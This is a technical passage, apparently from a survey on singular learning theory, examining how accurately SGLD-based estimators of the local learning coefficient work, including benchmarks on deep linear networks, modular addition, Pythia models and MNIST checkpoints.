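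Vaintrob has since described a case with no plateau in the measured range. In *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, a two-layer network with 128 hidden tanh units learns to output zero. All second derivatives vanish at the solution where every weight is zero, so the quadratic formula would give $\lambda(t) = 0$ there. But the network's output splits into a series of components with rapidly decreasing effects on the loss, and each begins to matter only when $t$ is large enough to resolve it. His sampled values of $\lambda(t)$ grew roughly as the square of $\log t$. He warns that sampling at low temperature is unreliable, and he has conceded that his original figure for the limit, 64, was wrong. The growth he measured is a finite-scale effect that does not depend on that figure. This kind of sloppiness comes from the higher-order terms of the loss, so detecting it requires sampling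 or a calculation specific to the model rather than a count of Hessian eigenvalues.

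## How is the local learning coefficient estimated, and how accurate is it where the answer is known?

Computing a local learning coefficient exactly requires a resolution of singularities, which is infeasible for nearly every network. Researchers instead estimate it by sampling weights near the solution and measuring how much the loss rises. The standard method, from Lau and colleagues, measures $\lambda(t)$ from the previous section at a single inverse temperature, using the training loss and an approximate sampler, and uses the result to estimate $\lambda$.

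### The estimator, step by step

Let $w^*$ be the trained parameter. The samples should come from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

The first term is the posterior at inverse temperature $t = n\beta$. The second is the tether, which replaces the small ball in the definition of the coefficient. The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and the procedure is as follows.

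1. Start at $w = w^*$.
2. Draw a minibatch of $m$ examples, compute the gradient of its average loss $L_m$, and change the weights by
$$\Delta w = -\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma(w-w^*)\Big] + \eta,$$
where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$ in every direction.
3. Repeat this for $T$ steps, recording the loss each time. Discard an initial stretch, the burn-in, during which the weights are still spreading out.
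4. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$:
$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\overline{L} - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

Step 2 is gradient descent with an extra pull back towards $w^*$ and added noise. The noise spreads the weights out until the gradient and the pull balance it. For a small step size, the long-run distribution of the weights is close to the target.

An exact sampler would also accept or reject each step at random to correct for the finite step size, but this requires a gradient over the whole data set at every step. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compared SGLD, which skips this correction, with a sampler that makes it. The two gave almost identical estimates on ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 20 units and data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This agreement supports using SGLD, but it doesn't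 show whether the estimates equal $\lambda$, because the exact coefficient of those networks is unknown.

Parts of the procedure also lack a proof. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the tether gives the same coefficient as a hard-edged ball, under conditions on $\gamma$ that they leave to future work. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* says that the SGLD version is probably biased even with unlimited data, by an amount that depends on the step size, and raises the question of whether this bias can be quantified. It can be for a quadratic loss if we ignore minibatch noise. The long-run contribution of a direction with curvature $h$ is then too large by the factor $1/(1-\epsilon(th+\gamma)/4)$, and the chain diverges once $\epsilon(th+\gamma)$ reaches 4.

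Lau and colleagues recommend choosing the step size so that an exact sampler would accept 90 to 95% of the steps, running the chain until the recorded loss is flat, and keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10. They warn that if the loss is still drifting slowly upward, the estimate can be much too low. Estimates can also be negative, usually because $w^*$ is not a minimum. The next section discusses negative estimates.

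### Where the temperature comes from

The original recipe sets $\beta = 1/\log n$, a value that Watanabe derived for a different purpose, estimating the free energy from samples at one temperature. Let $F(\beta) = -\log\int e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$. Then $F(0) = 0$ and $F(1) = F_n$. As before, the slope is the average loss, here $\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n]$, so

$$F_n = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n]\,d\beta.$$

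The average total loss falls steadily as $\beta$ rises, so it equals the free energy $F_n$ at exactly one value of $\beta$. To leading order, the average total loss is $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda/\beta$ and the free energy is $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$, so the two agree when $\beta = 1/\log n$.

Nothing singles out this temperature if one wants only $\lambda$. Watanabe's theorem covers $\beta = \beta_0/\log n$ for any positive constant $\beta_0$, and with an ideal sampler it gives

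$$\hat\lambda \approx \lambda + U_n\sqrt{\lambda\beta/2},$$

where $U_n$ is a random number of order one that depends on the training set. For $\lambda = 100$ the random term is about 7 at $\beta = 1$, and about 1.9 at $\beta = 1/\log n$ with a million examples. A small $\beta$ therefore reduces the noise due to the particular training set, but it also lowers $t$, and with it the resolution.

In practice, researchers choose the temperature mostly to make the sampler work well. Chen and Murfet (2025) explain in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that SGLD behaves better at values of the inverse temperature $\beta$ other than $1/\log n$. As *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* notes, the estimator depends on $n$ and $\beta$ only through their product, so papers often report just $n\beta$. For experiments on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chen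 and Murfet report $n\beta = 10$. Watanabe's formula, $\beta = 1/\log n$, would give this value for a data set of about 36 examples.

### What the settings resolve

The other settings for Pythia-6.9B were $\gamma = 300$, 100 steps, and a step size of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$. From these numbers and the quadratic approximation one can calculate what such a chain would measure. After $s$ steps, a direction with curvature $h$ contributes

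$$\frac12\cdot\frac{th}{th+\gamma}\cdot\Big(1-e^{-\epsilon(th+\gamma)s}\Big)$$

to the estimate, up to small corrections for the finite step size. The middle factor is the threshold from the previous section. With these settings, a direction reaches half its full weight only at a curvature of $\gamma/t = 30$.

The last factor describes how far the chain has spread. For a nearly flat direction the exponent is $\epsilon\gamma s$, which after 100 steps is 3 at the larger step size and 0.3 at the smaller. Averaged over the whole chain, with no burn-in, the contribution is about 68% of its stationary value at the larger step size and 14% at the smaller. The table covers some steeper directions, each of which would contribute 0.5 in the limit that defines $\lambda$.

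| Curvature $h$ | Stationary value at $t = 10$ | 100 steps, $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ | 100 steps, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 150 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Chen and Murfet cite the curvature of 150 as an estimate for the steepest direction of a small trained ResNet. They found no measurements for large transformers. At the smaller step size, even a direction this steep would count for less than half its full weight.

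If most of the curvatures $h_i$ are far below 30, the stationary estimate is approximately $\frac{t}{2\gamma}\sum_i h_i$, or one sixtieth of their sum. That sum is an old measure of sharpness and, unlike $\lambda$, depends on the scale of the weights.

Chen and Murfet decompose the distribution of text into patterns, ordered by strength, and prove that under certain conditions the weak patterns barely affect the estimator. They therefore present such an estimate as describing an effective distribution without the weak patterns, rather than as the coefficient of the full problem. Raising $\beta$ brings in weaker patterns, such as rarer pairs of words, which fits the picture of $t$ as a resolution. But one of the theorem's conditions is that $n\beta$ times the largest curvature stays below $\gamma$, which for Pythia-6.9B means that every curvature must be below 30. In the quadratic approximation,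 the theorem therefore applies only where every direction counts for less than half its full weight. Chen and Murfet suggest halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$ to cover steeper landscapes, which would raise the threshold from 30 to 120.

### Deep linear networks

Checking an estimate of $\lambda$ requires networks whose coefficient is known exactly. The largest class of these is deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. The function they compute is simple, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the set of solutions has a complicated geometry. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the coefficient of a deep linear network with any number of layers and any widths.

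Furman and Lau, and then Lau and colleagues, generated random deep linear networks with about a thousand to a hundred million parameters and compared the estimates with Aoyagi's exact values. The largest group had 54 networks, with up to 40 hidden layers and widths of 500 to 3,000. The estimates followed the exact values at all sizes. They remained accurate when $w^*$ was a solution found by SGD instead of the one that generated the data, even though the estimator then uses the training data twice.

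Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest local coefficient among all solutions, but these experiments measured the local coefficient at a randomly chosen solution. The formula's value was therefore only a lower bound on the true local coefficient, so an estimate that matched it could still have been too low.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity with a benchmark of two kinds of points where they know the local coefficient. "Special" points are the most degenerate solutions, where the local coefficient equals the global one. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested these in networks of up to a hundred million parameters. "Generic" points are solutions of arbitrary degeneracy. Calculating the exact coefficient at these points requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limits the networks to about ten thousand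 parameters.

SGLD did worse than in the earlier results. It was accurate at generic points but consistently underestimated the coefficient at special ones. In the ten-million-parameter networks, it came close to the exact value at special points only for step sizes at which many of its chains diverged. A variant with RMSProp preconditioning, which adjusts each weight's step size according to the size of its recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks correctly more often. However, it overestimated the coefficient at generic points.

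The quadratic model suggests why it helps to give each weight its own step size. With a single step size $\epsilon$, the steepest direction limits $\epsilon$, because the chain diverges when $\epsilon(th+\gamma)$ reaches 4. The chain needs roughly $1/(\epsilon th)$ steps to spread out along a direction of curvature $h$. If one accepts an 11% overestimate in the steepest direction and wants to count directions a million times less curved, the chain needs about 2.5 million steps. The longest chains that Lau and colleagues used had 50,000. Preconditioning with a separate step size for each weight can shorten the chain when the steep and shallow directions roughly line up with individual weights.

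SGLD's success on deep linear networks is surprising, because proofs that it converges generally assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. With $N$ layers the loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the gradient grows much faster, and the simplest Langevin samplers provably diverge in such cases. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of short local chains as an open theoretical problem.

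Deep linear networks are also unusually favourable to the estimator, for several reasons.

- Their curvatures have a gap. Hitchcock and Hoogland construct each solution from matrices of zeros and ones, then apply random changes of basis that stretch or shrink any direction by a factor of at most 1.65. This keeps the nonzero curvatures well away from zero. There are exactly flat directions but no sloppy ones, so at generic points $\lambda(t)$ should have a long plateau at the height $\lambda$, and any temperature on that plateau gives the right answer.
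- In the experiments of Lau and colleagues the labels had no noise. Every example is fitted perfectly at the true solution, so the minibatch gradients all vanish there and add little to the sampler's noise. With up to a million examples and at most 3,000 inputs, the training loss also has the same set of minima as the population loss.
- Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in deep linear networks $\lambda$ is always half the local codimension, the number of independent constraints that define the solutions nearby. In general this is only an upper bound. The loss $u^4$ imposes one constraint but has $\lambda = 1/4$, and the benchmark contains nothing of that kind.

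The settings also differed greatly. With a million examples, Lau and colleagues sampled at $t = 10^6/\log 10^6 \approx 72{,}000$ with $\gamma = 1$. At equilibrium, these settings would half count a direction with a curvature of about $10^{-5}$. Their longest chains were too short to reach equilibrium in such flat directions, and by the formula above would half count a direction with a curvature of about 0.01, which is still 3,000 times lower than the threshold of 30 for Pythia-6.9B. Success on deep linear networks therefore shows that SGLD can recover the coefficient at large scale when the spectrum has a gap and $t$ is high enough to resolve everything above it. It does not validate much coarser settings on networks that may have no gap.

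*Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact local coefficients for another model and suggests testing the SGLD estimator on it.

### Modular addition

Modular addition provides a test on nonlinear networks, although the theoretical value is less certain. The task is to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by a prime $p$. Small networks learn circuits that represent numbers as points on a circle, usually several per network, each based on a different frequency. Researchers understand these circuits well enough to calculate how many dimensions an idealised network with a single circuit would need.

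A team at a hackathon in Melbourne in October 2023 ran the SGLD estimator on such networks, averaging over five training and sampling runs for each prime. The estimates grew almost exactly linearly in $p$, as the theory predicts, with a slope about twice the value for one circuit. They depended little on network size, even though the largest network had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest. They also hardly depended on the number of circuits. For the largest prime, networks with four to seven circuits had estimates within about 10% of each other.

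A count of positive curvatures would instead either grow with the number of circuits or, if a single intact circuit is enough for a low loss, fall to zero. The team suggested that the low-loss region is a union of pieces, one for each small set of circuits, and that the sampler explores a piece in which two circuits stay intact. This would explain the factor of two, but they did not test it directly.

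For comparison, they trained networks on random operation tables, which have no underlying rule and can only be memorised. The estimates for these networks grew roughly as $p^2$ and, up to $p = 25$, matched the number of memorised training pairs apart from a constant offset. The fit worsened for larger $p$, possibly because the networks were too small to memorise everything.

The contrast between linear and quadratic growth is good evidence that the estimator distinguishes a learned rule from a memorised table, since no constant error could produce it. It is weaker evidence of absolute accuracy. The task has only $p^2$ possible inputs, each with one right answer, and under cross-entropy a network that gets them all right can always lower its loss further by scaling up its outputs. The loss then has no minimum at finite weights, so the trained network has no exact local coefficient to compare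 with the estimate. The theoretical figure is for an idealised circuit. The team also found the estimates noisier when training had not brought the loss close to zero, as happened in their runs for primes above 50.

### Networks without a known answer

On other networks, researchers have to tune the sampler without knowing the right value, and their settings vary a lot. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the settings for five experiments, with step sizes from $3\times10^{-3}$ down to $10^{-5}$ and chains of 400 to 2,000 steps. If we repeat the Pythia-6.9B calculation and average over the whole chain, a nearly flat direction would reach about 87% of its stationary value in one experiment and 1% in another. This makes estimates from different experiments hard to compare, even if each chain looks stable.

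Settings tuned on one network can also fail on another. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings fixed on a network with GELU units (a smooth relative of ReLU) gave an estimate of 157 ± 57 on a network with squared ReLU units. The estimator gave 147 ± 2 when restricted to one block of that network, and a negative value for a single dead unit, though a true coefficient is never negative. Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated coefficients for attention heads in a small language model, and found that plain SGLD with too large a step size can return plausible but wrong values without warning. The RMSProp version of SGLD returned errors instead, which they count as an advantage.

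The most detailed study of a pretrained language model so far is Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, which examined Pythia-1B on a task of closing nested brackets. They ran SGLD on each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and MLP blocks) at 154 points in training. The chains moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so they were no longer sampling the neighbourhood of the trained weights.

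The tether barely limited how far these chains moved. For one attention head, the settings were $\gamma = 0.012$, a step size of $2.5\times10^{-5}$ and 160 steps. Over those steps, the injected noise alone moves a weight by about 0.06, while the tether would allow about 9, so the number of steps effectively set the size of the neighbourhood. The settings for Pythia-6.9B have a much stronger tether, but they still allow each weight to move by 0.03 to 0.06 in a nearly flat direction. If that model's weights are of similar size, its chains also leave the region where predictions stay the same.

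The chains on Pythia-1B had not settled either. The average loss was still rising after the nominal burn-in in 90.5% of cases. Averaging over only the last 60 steps, instead of the whole chain, typically raised the estimate by a factor of 1.9. The ranking of the components hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions.

Strengthening the tether did not solve the problem, because when it was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples from these chains reflected little besides the tether. Ji and colleagues therefore computed the curvatures of every component directly and applied the quadratic formula for $\lambda(t)$. They measured loss as the divergence from the trained model's predictions, which makes the trained weights a minimum by construction. At the highest resolutions where they checked the formula by sampling, terms beyond the quadratic changed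 the result by a median of 0.03%.

The curvatures had no gap. As $t/\gamma$ rose from $10^4$ to $10^6$, the estimate grew approximately as its 0.6th power, a factor of about 16, with no sign of levelling off. The power-law spectra in the previous section behave the same way, and this growth rate corresponds to curvatures that fall off roughly as $i^{-1.7}$. On such a spectrum, better sampling makes the estimate of $\lambda(t)$ more accurate but does not bring it closer to $\lambda$. This evidence comes from one model, one artificial task and one choice of coordinates, but it covers the case that the deep linear benchmark leaves out.

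*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses a noise-corrected variance of the loss instead of its mean, but this does not avoid the difficulty, because the variance also depends on $t$ when the spectrum has no gap.

Many applications need only comparisons between networks. Lau and colleagues say they cannot calibrate their estimates for ResNet-18 image classifiers because the true values are unknown, and they compare only networks sampled with the same settings. In their comparisons, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. A constant error would not affect such comparisons, but limited resolution can reverse them. Solutions $A$ and $B$ from the previous section have exact coefficients of 100 and 505, but with a million examples, $\beta = 1/\log n$, $\gamma = 1$ and a perfect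 sampler, their estimates would be 100 and about 39. These estimates reverse the exact ranking, though they agree with the posterior at that sample size.

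## What does the estimate mean when the network is not at a minimum?

The definition of the local learning coefficient requires $w^*$ to be a local minimum of the population loss. Training rarely stops at one, and researchers also apply the estimator to checkpoints, the weights saved at intervals while the loss is still falling. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate through the training of small transformers and acknowledge that their checkpoints typically violate the condition. With a strong enough tether, the estimates were stable throughout training, although one would expect chains started far from a minimum to move to lower loss and give meaningless results. Hoogland and colleagues don't find it surprising that the estimator works close to a minimum, since Lau and colleagues had already tested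 it on solutions found by SGD, but they call the explanation for its stability elsewhere an open problem.

### The effect of a slope

Suppose that the loss near $w^*$ is exactly linear, $L(w^*+x) = L(w^*) + g\cdot x$, where $g$ is the gradient. The tethered distribution is then

$$p(x) \propto \exp\!\Big(-t\,g\cdot x - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|x\|^2\Big).$$

Completing the square gives a Gaussian with variance $1/\gamma$ in every direction, centred at $-tg/\gamma$ instead of at $w^*$. The average loss is therefore below the loss at $w^*$ by $t\|g\|^2/\gamma$, and the usual estimate, $t$ times the average rise in loss, comes out as

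$$\hat\lambda_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{t^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, a June 2026 paper by Yingjia Cai, derives this result and extends it to a loss with curvature. Let $r_i = th_i/(th_i+\gamma)$, the fraction by which a direction of curvature $h_i$ counts. If the loss also has slope $g_i$ along that direction, its contribution to the estimate is

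$$\frac{r_i}{2} - \frac{t^2g_i^2}{\gamma}\,(1-r_i)\Big(1-\frac{r_i}{2}\Big).$$

The first term is what the direction would contribute at a minimum, and the second is the error due to the slope. In a direction that counts almost fully, the error is close to $-t\delta_i$, where $\delta_i = g_i^2/(2h_i)$ is how much the loss would fall if the network moved to the minimum along that direction. A loss 0.01 above a nearby minimum can therefore lower a checkpoint's estimate by 100 at $t = 10{,}000$, but by at most 0.1 at $t = 10$.

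Negative curvature, as at a saddle point, lowers the estimate even where the gradient is zero, because it makes $r_i$ negative. For example, a direction with $h_i = -\gamma/(2t)$ contributes $-\tfrac12$ to the estimate. If $h_i$ is below $-\gamma/t$, the tether is too weak to keep the chain from drifting away, and the quadratic formula no longer applies.

The resolution of the estimate depends only on the ratio $t/\gamma$, while the slope error grows with $t$, so halving both $t$ and $\gamma$ halves the error without changing the resolution. It also widens the neighbourhood, because the samples can spread by about $1/\sqrt\gamma$ in each weight, and the loss may behave quite differently at that distance.

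A short chain also has a smaller slope error than a long one, because after $s$ steps of size $\epsilon$ on a linear slope, the centre of the samples has moved only a fraction $1-e^{-\epsilon\gamma s/2}$ of the way to its final position. The table applies this to three sets of published settings. The first two, from Hoogland and colleagues and from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll and colleagues, 2025), are for small transformers trained to do linear regression on examples given in the input. The third is from the Pythia-6.9B experiment in the previous section.

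| Settings | $t$ | $\gamma$ | Slope error at equilibrium | Slope error over the actual chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | 67 | 67 | $-67\,\|g\|^2$ | $-67\,\|g\|^2$ |
| Carroll and colleagues | 30 | 0.01 | $-90{,}000\,\|g\|^2$ | $-73\,\|g\|^2$ |
| Chen and Murfet | 10 | 300 | $-0.33\,\|g\|^2$ | $-0.16\,\|g\|^2$ or $-0.02\,\|g\|^2$ |

On a linear slope, the first two settings give nearly the same error for different reasons. In the first experiment, the tether stops the chain. In the second, it has almost no effect, and the drift is limited only because the chain ends after 4,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues chose a step size in a range where the estimate hardly depended on it, and compared the start and end of each chain after burn-in. The difference was below 1% at 16 of the 25 checkpoints. The Geweke diagnostic, a standard convergence test, indicated that most of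 the chains were far from converged, but they discounted this result because the test detects trends too small to matter in practice. On a slope, those trends would matter if the chains ran for much longer.

For the Pythia-6.9B settings, the stability is easier to explain. Chen and Murfet cite gradient norms below 10, apart from rare spikes, in a recent training run of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. A norm of 1 would shift the estimate by at most a third, and a norm of 10 by at most 33. The reported norms probably overstate the slope, because gradients measured on batches include sampling noise. The small $t$ and strong tether limit the shift, but they also make the resolution so coarse.

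When the slope error is large enough, the estimate turns negative. According to *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), this means the chain found a substantial volume of parameters with lower loss, so $w^*$ was not a minimum. A chain can also leave a genuine critical point. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), some negative estimates came from chains that dropped from one solution to another with lower loss because the step size was wrong for the first. For a comparison with tuned step sizes, the researchers discarded every chain with more than 5% of its samples at lower loss than the starting point.

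Such a filter detects escapes, but it can miss moderate slopes. Suppose a slope lowers an estimate from 100 to 60. The typical sample has an excess loss of $60/t$, with a spread of perhaps $10/t$, so almost every sample is still above the starting loss, and the chain passes the filter even though its estimate is 40% too low.

### Using the variance instead of the mean

The mean-based estimate goes wrong on a slope partly because it uses $L(w^*)$ as its baseline. The variance of the loss needs no baseline, since adding a constant to every loss leaves it unchanged. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proposed the estimator

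$$\hat\lambda_{\text{var}} = t^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t(L_n).$$

This estimate is the learning capacity $C(t)$ from the discussion of temperature sweeps, measured at a single temperature. Imai proved that it converges to $\lambda$ as the number of samples $n$ grows, with $\beta$ proportional to $1/\log n$. In the expansion he uses, its random error from the particular training set is half that of the mean-based estimate with an exact baseline.

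The estimator did well on models with known coefficients. Imai fitted a mixture of two Gaussians to data from a single Gaussian, where $\lambda = 0.75$, using 1,000 simulated data sets of each size. The average estimate was 0.835 with 50 examples and 0.764 with 1,000. Individual estimates varied by about 0.14 at every size, and averaging over 100 data sets reduced this to 0.013. He also tested 15 cases of reduced-rank regression, with coefficients from 5.5 to 17.5. The average estimate over 100 data sets was within 0.35 of the exact value in every case. These models are small enough to evaluate the loss on the full data set at every sample, and the sampler explored the whole posterior without being held near one point.

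Removing the baseline does not remove the slope. On the linear loss from before, the samples spread along the slope and their losses vary, which gives

$$\hat\lambda_{\text{var}} = +\frac{t^2\|g\|^2}{\gamma}.$$

This error has the same size as before and the opposite sign. When the loss also has curvature, direction $i$ contributes

$$\frac{r_i^2}{2} + \frac{t^2g_i^2}{\gamma}\,(1-r_i)^3.$$

The cube makes a big difference in steep directions. If a direction counts for 90%, the slope error is 55 times smaller in the variance than in the mean. In nearly flat directions the two errors are equally large. So the variance is much better than the mean only if most of the remaining slope is along directions that already count.

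Another problem with using the variance for neural networks is that the loss on a minibatch differs from the true loss by random noise. This noise averages out of the mean, but its own variance is multiplied by $t^2$ and added to the result. In a test by Cai with $K(u) = u^2$ and $t = 10{,}000$, each loss evaluation had noise with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Even after averaging 64 evaluations at each sampled point, the noise added 6.25 to a variance whose true value is about 0.5.

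Cai corrects the estimate by evaluating the loss at the same weights on several independent minibatches. These evaluations differ only because of noise, so one can estimate the noise and subtract it. In the test with $u^2$, this reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58, close to the 0.55 that an infinitely long chain would give at that step size. For $u^2v^2$, the corrected estimate was 0.43 ± 0.10, and the exact value at that temperature and tether is 0.42.

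The correction comes with a theorem, but the theorem covers less than one might hope. Cai separates three quantities that such a number might estimate:

- The finite-path value is $t^2$ times the variance of the true loss over the points that one particular chain visited. The corrected estimate is unbiased for this value even if the chain has not converged, provided that the evaluation batches are fresh and independent of the batches that drive the chain.
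- The finite-scale value is $t^2$ times the variance under the tethered distribution itself, at the chosen $t$ and $\gamma$. To reach it, the chain must also run long enough to forget its starting point, with steps small enough not to distort the distribution.
- The asymptotic value is $\lambda$. This further requires $w^*$ to be a stationary point, the samples to stay in the intended region, and $t$ to go to infinity.

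At a checkpoint where the loss gradient is nonzero, only the first two targets are available. Mean-based estimates have the same three possible targets, and most of the disagreements in the previous section come from treating the first as the third.

### The gap between mean and variance

A single chain gives both estimates, and comparing them is informative. At a minimum of a quadratic loss, the mean gives $\tfrac12\sum_i r_i$ and the variance gives $\tfrac12\sum_i r_i^2$, so the gap is

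$$\hat\lambda_{\text{mean}} - \hat\lambda_{\text{var}} = \frac12\sum_i r_i(1-r_i).$$

Directions that count fully or not at all add nothing to the gap between the mean-based and variance-based estimates, and a half-counted direction adds the most, $1/8$. For the worked spectrum at $t = 10^5$, the mean-based estimate is 100 and the variance-based estimate is 58. About 41 of that gap of 42 comes from the thousand sloppiest directions, each of which counts as 9% of a full direction. At $t = 10^9$, where every direction counts almost fully, the gap falls to 0.5.

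The identity for $C(t)$ implies that the gap is also the derivative of $\lambda(t)$ with respect to $\log t$. One chain at one temperature therefore gives both the estimate and its rate of change with $\log t$, without a temperature sweep. A large gap is a clear reason not to treat the estimate as $\lambda$.

A small gap is weaker evidence, because it can also mean that the remaining directions are too flat to contribute much. The earlier solution $B$ has ten curvatures of 1 and a thousand of $10^{-6}$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $t = 1{,}000$, its mean is 5.5 and its variance is 5.0, but the limit of the mean as $t \to \infty$ is 505.

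The sign of the gap helps to detect slopes. At a quadratic minimum the variance cannot exceed the mean, since each $r_i$ is between 0 and 1. A slope lowers the mean and raises the variance, so a variance above the mean suggests that the checkpoint is not at a minimum. The variance can also exceed the mean at a minimum, either because $\lambda(t)$ falls as $t$ rises, as it did for $w^4/(1+w^2)$, or because a large step size inflates the variance more than the mean. Even so, this check can catch slopes too small to make the mean-based estimate negative.

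### Five training runs on MNIST

Cai applied both estimators to five small ReLU networks during 100 epochs (passes through the data) of training on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The inverse temperature was 10,000, and in the main experiment the tether allowed each weight to move by about the typical size of the network's weights. The averages over the five networks include these values:

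| Epoch | Training loss | Mean-based estimate | Raw variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.303 | −15,513 | 5,709 | 4,650 |
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 7 | 0.266 | −34 | 2,140 | 322 |
| 9 | 0.236 | 15 | 1,955 | 296 |
| 26 | 0.109 | 193 | 1,058 | 194 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Dividing the estimate at epoch 0 by $t$ shows that the average loss along the chains was 1.55 lower than at the start, which put it at about 0.75. One epoch of ordinary training brought the loss only to 0.79. The sampler had trained the network, so the estimate does not measure the complexity of the initial weights.

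The mean-based estimate is positive from epoch 9 onward, so its sign no longer indicates a problem, but the corrected variance stays above the mean until epoch 26. At epoch 9 the variance is about twenty times the mean, far more than expected from the step size. The estimates from epoch 9 to the mid-twenties therefore look like the sum of a positive contribution from curvature and a negative one from the slope. Some of their steady rise may come from the slope disappearing rather than from the network becoming more complex.

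In each of the five runs, the corrected variance fell by 86 to 88% after the first epoch, reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, and then rose by 28 to 39% by the end of training. The raw variance kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every run, because its noise shrank by more than the corrected variance grew. Noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100.

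Cai's further checks suggest that the rebound is not a late rise in complexity. In one check, Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss, computed from the full-data gradient at the checkpoint, from the losses along each chain. A rebound caused by curvature alone should survive this subtraction. Instead, the average change from epoch 40 to epoch 100 went from +48 to −65, with a large spread, and only two of the five runs still showed a rise. Most of the original increase came from the covariance between the linear part and the rest of the loss. Cai therefore treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic at a stated scale, not as a learning coefficient or a pure measure of curvature. The residual left after the subtraction is too sensitive to the tether to replace the corrected variance.

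The choice of baseline alone can determine whether the mean-based curve rises or falls, and so whether the network seems to become more or less complex during training. The estimate rises from epoch 1 to epoch 40 and again from epoch 40 to epoch 100 if the baseline is the checkpoint's own loss. It falls over both periods if the baseline is the lowest loss along each chain, or the lowest loss from the chain at the final checkpoint.

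Cai also repeated the measurements at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with the tether's width set to half, twice and four times its main value. The late rebound appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of run and width, so it is a reproducible feature of the measurement, but its size depended on the width. At epoch 40 the corrected variance was 65 with the narrowest tether and 840 with the widest. The eightfold increase in width corresponds to a 64-fold decrease in $\gamma$, so the estimate grew overall roughly as $(t/\gamma)^{0.6}$. This is close to the growth that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B, although here it slowed at the widest setting and the slope may have contributed. Again, there is no plateau from which to read off $\lambda$.

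### An effective data distribution

Hoogland and colleagues suggested another reason why estimates at checkpoints might be meaningful. The estimator could be measuring the learning coefficient of a different loss function, one that has a critical point at the current weights. For models that predict text, one candidate is the loss on Chen and Murfet's effective distribution, which leaves out the weak patterns in the data that the network has not learned.

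To define patterns, they arrange the probabilities $q(y|x)$ of each continuation $y$ after each context $x$ in a matrix. They then apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$q(y|x) = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,u_\alpha(y)\,v_\alpha(x).$$

Each piece, or mode, links a group of contexts to the continuations that tend to follow them, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ gives its strength. If $x$ is always followed by $y$, and $y$ never follows anything else, the pair forms its own mode, whose strength is the square root of the probability of $x$. Real modes are less tidy. In the Pile, a large collection of text, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the next word "to". Another links text inside brackets to a closing bracket.

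Chen and Murfet choose a cutoff and drop all modes weaker than it. The result may contain negative numbers, so they define the effective distribution as the proper probability distribution, among those built from the remaining modes, that is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Their main theorem compares two SGLD chains that start from the same weights and receive the same injected noise. One uses gradients from the true distribution and the other from the effective one. The theorem requires four bounds that hold throughout the region the chains visit:

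- The gradients of the two losses differ by less than $A$.
- The two losses themselves differ by less than $B$.
- The gradient of the loss changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, with $tM < \gamma$ and a small enough step size.
- The loss changes by at most $Q$ per unit of distance.

With a constant step size, and with enough data and large enough minibatches, the two estimates then differ with high probability by less than about

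$$\frac{tQA}{\gamma/t - M} + 2tB.$$

The proof tracks the distance between the chains. At each step, the difference between the two distributions pushes the chains apart by at most $\epsilon tA/2$. The tether pulls them together by a fraction $\epsilon\gamma/2$ of their distance, and the curvature can push them apart by a fraction of at most $\epsilon tM/2$. If the tether is stronger than the curvature, the distance between the chains never exceeds $A/(\gamma/t - M)$. The first term of the bound converts this distance into a difference in loss, and the second accounts for the difference between the two loss functions.

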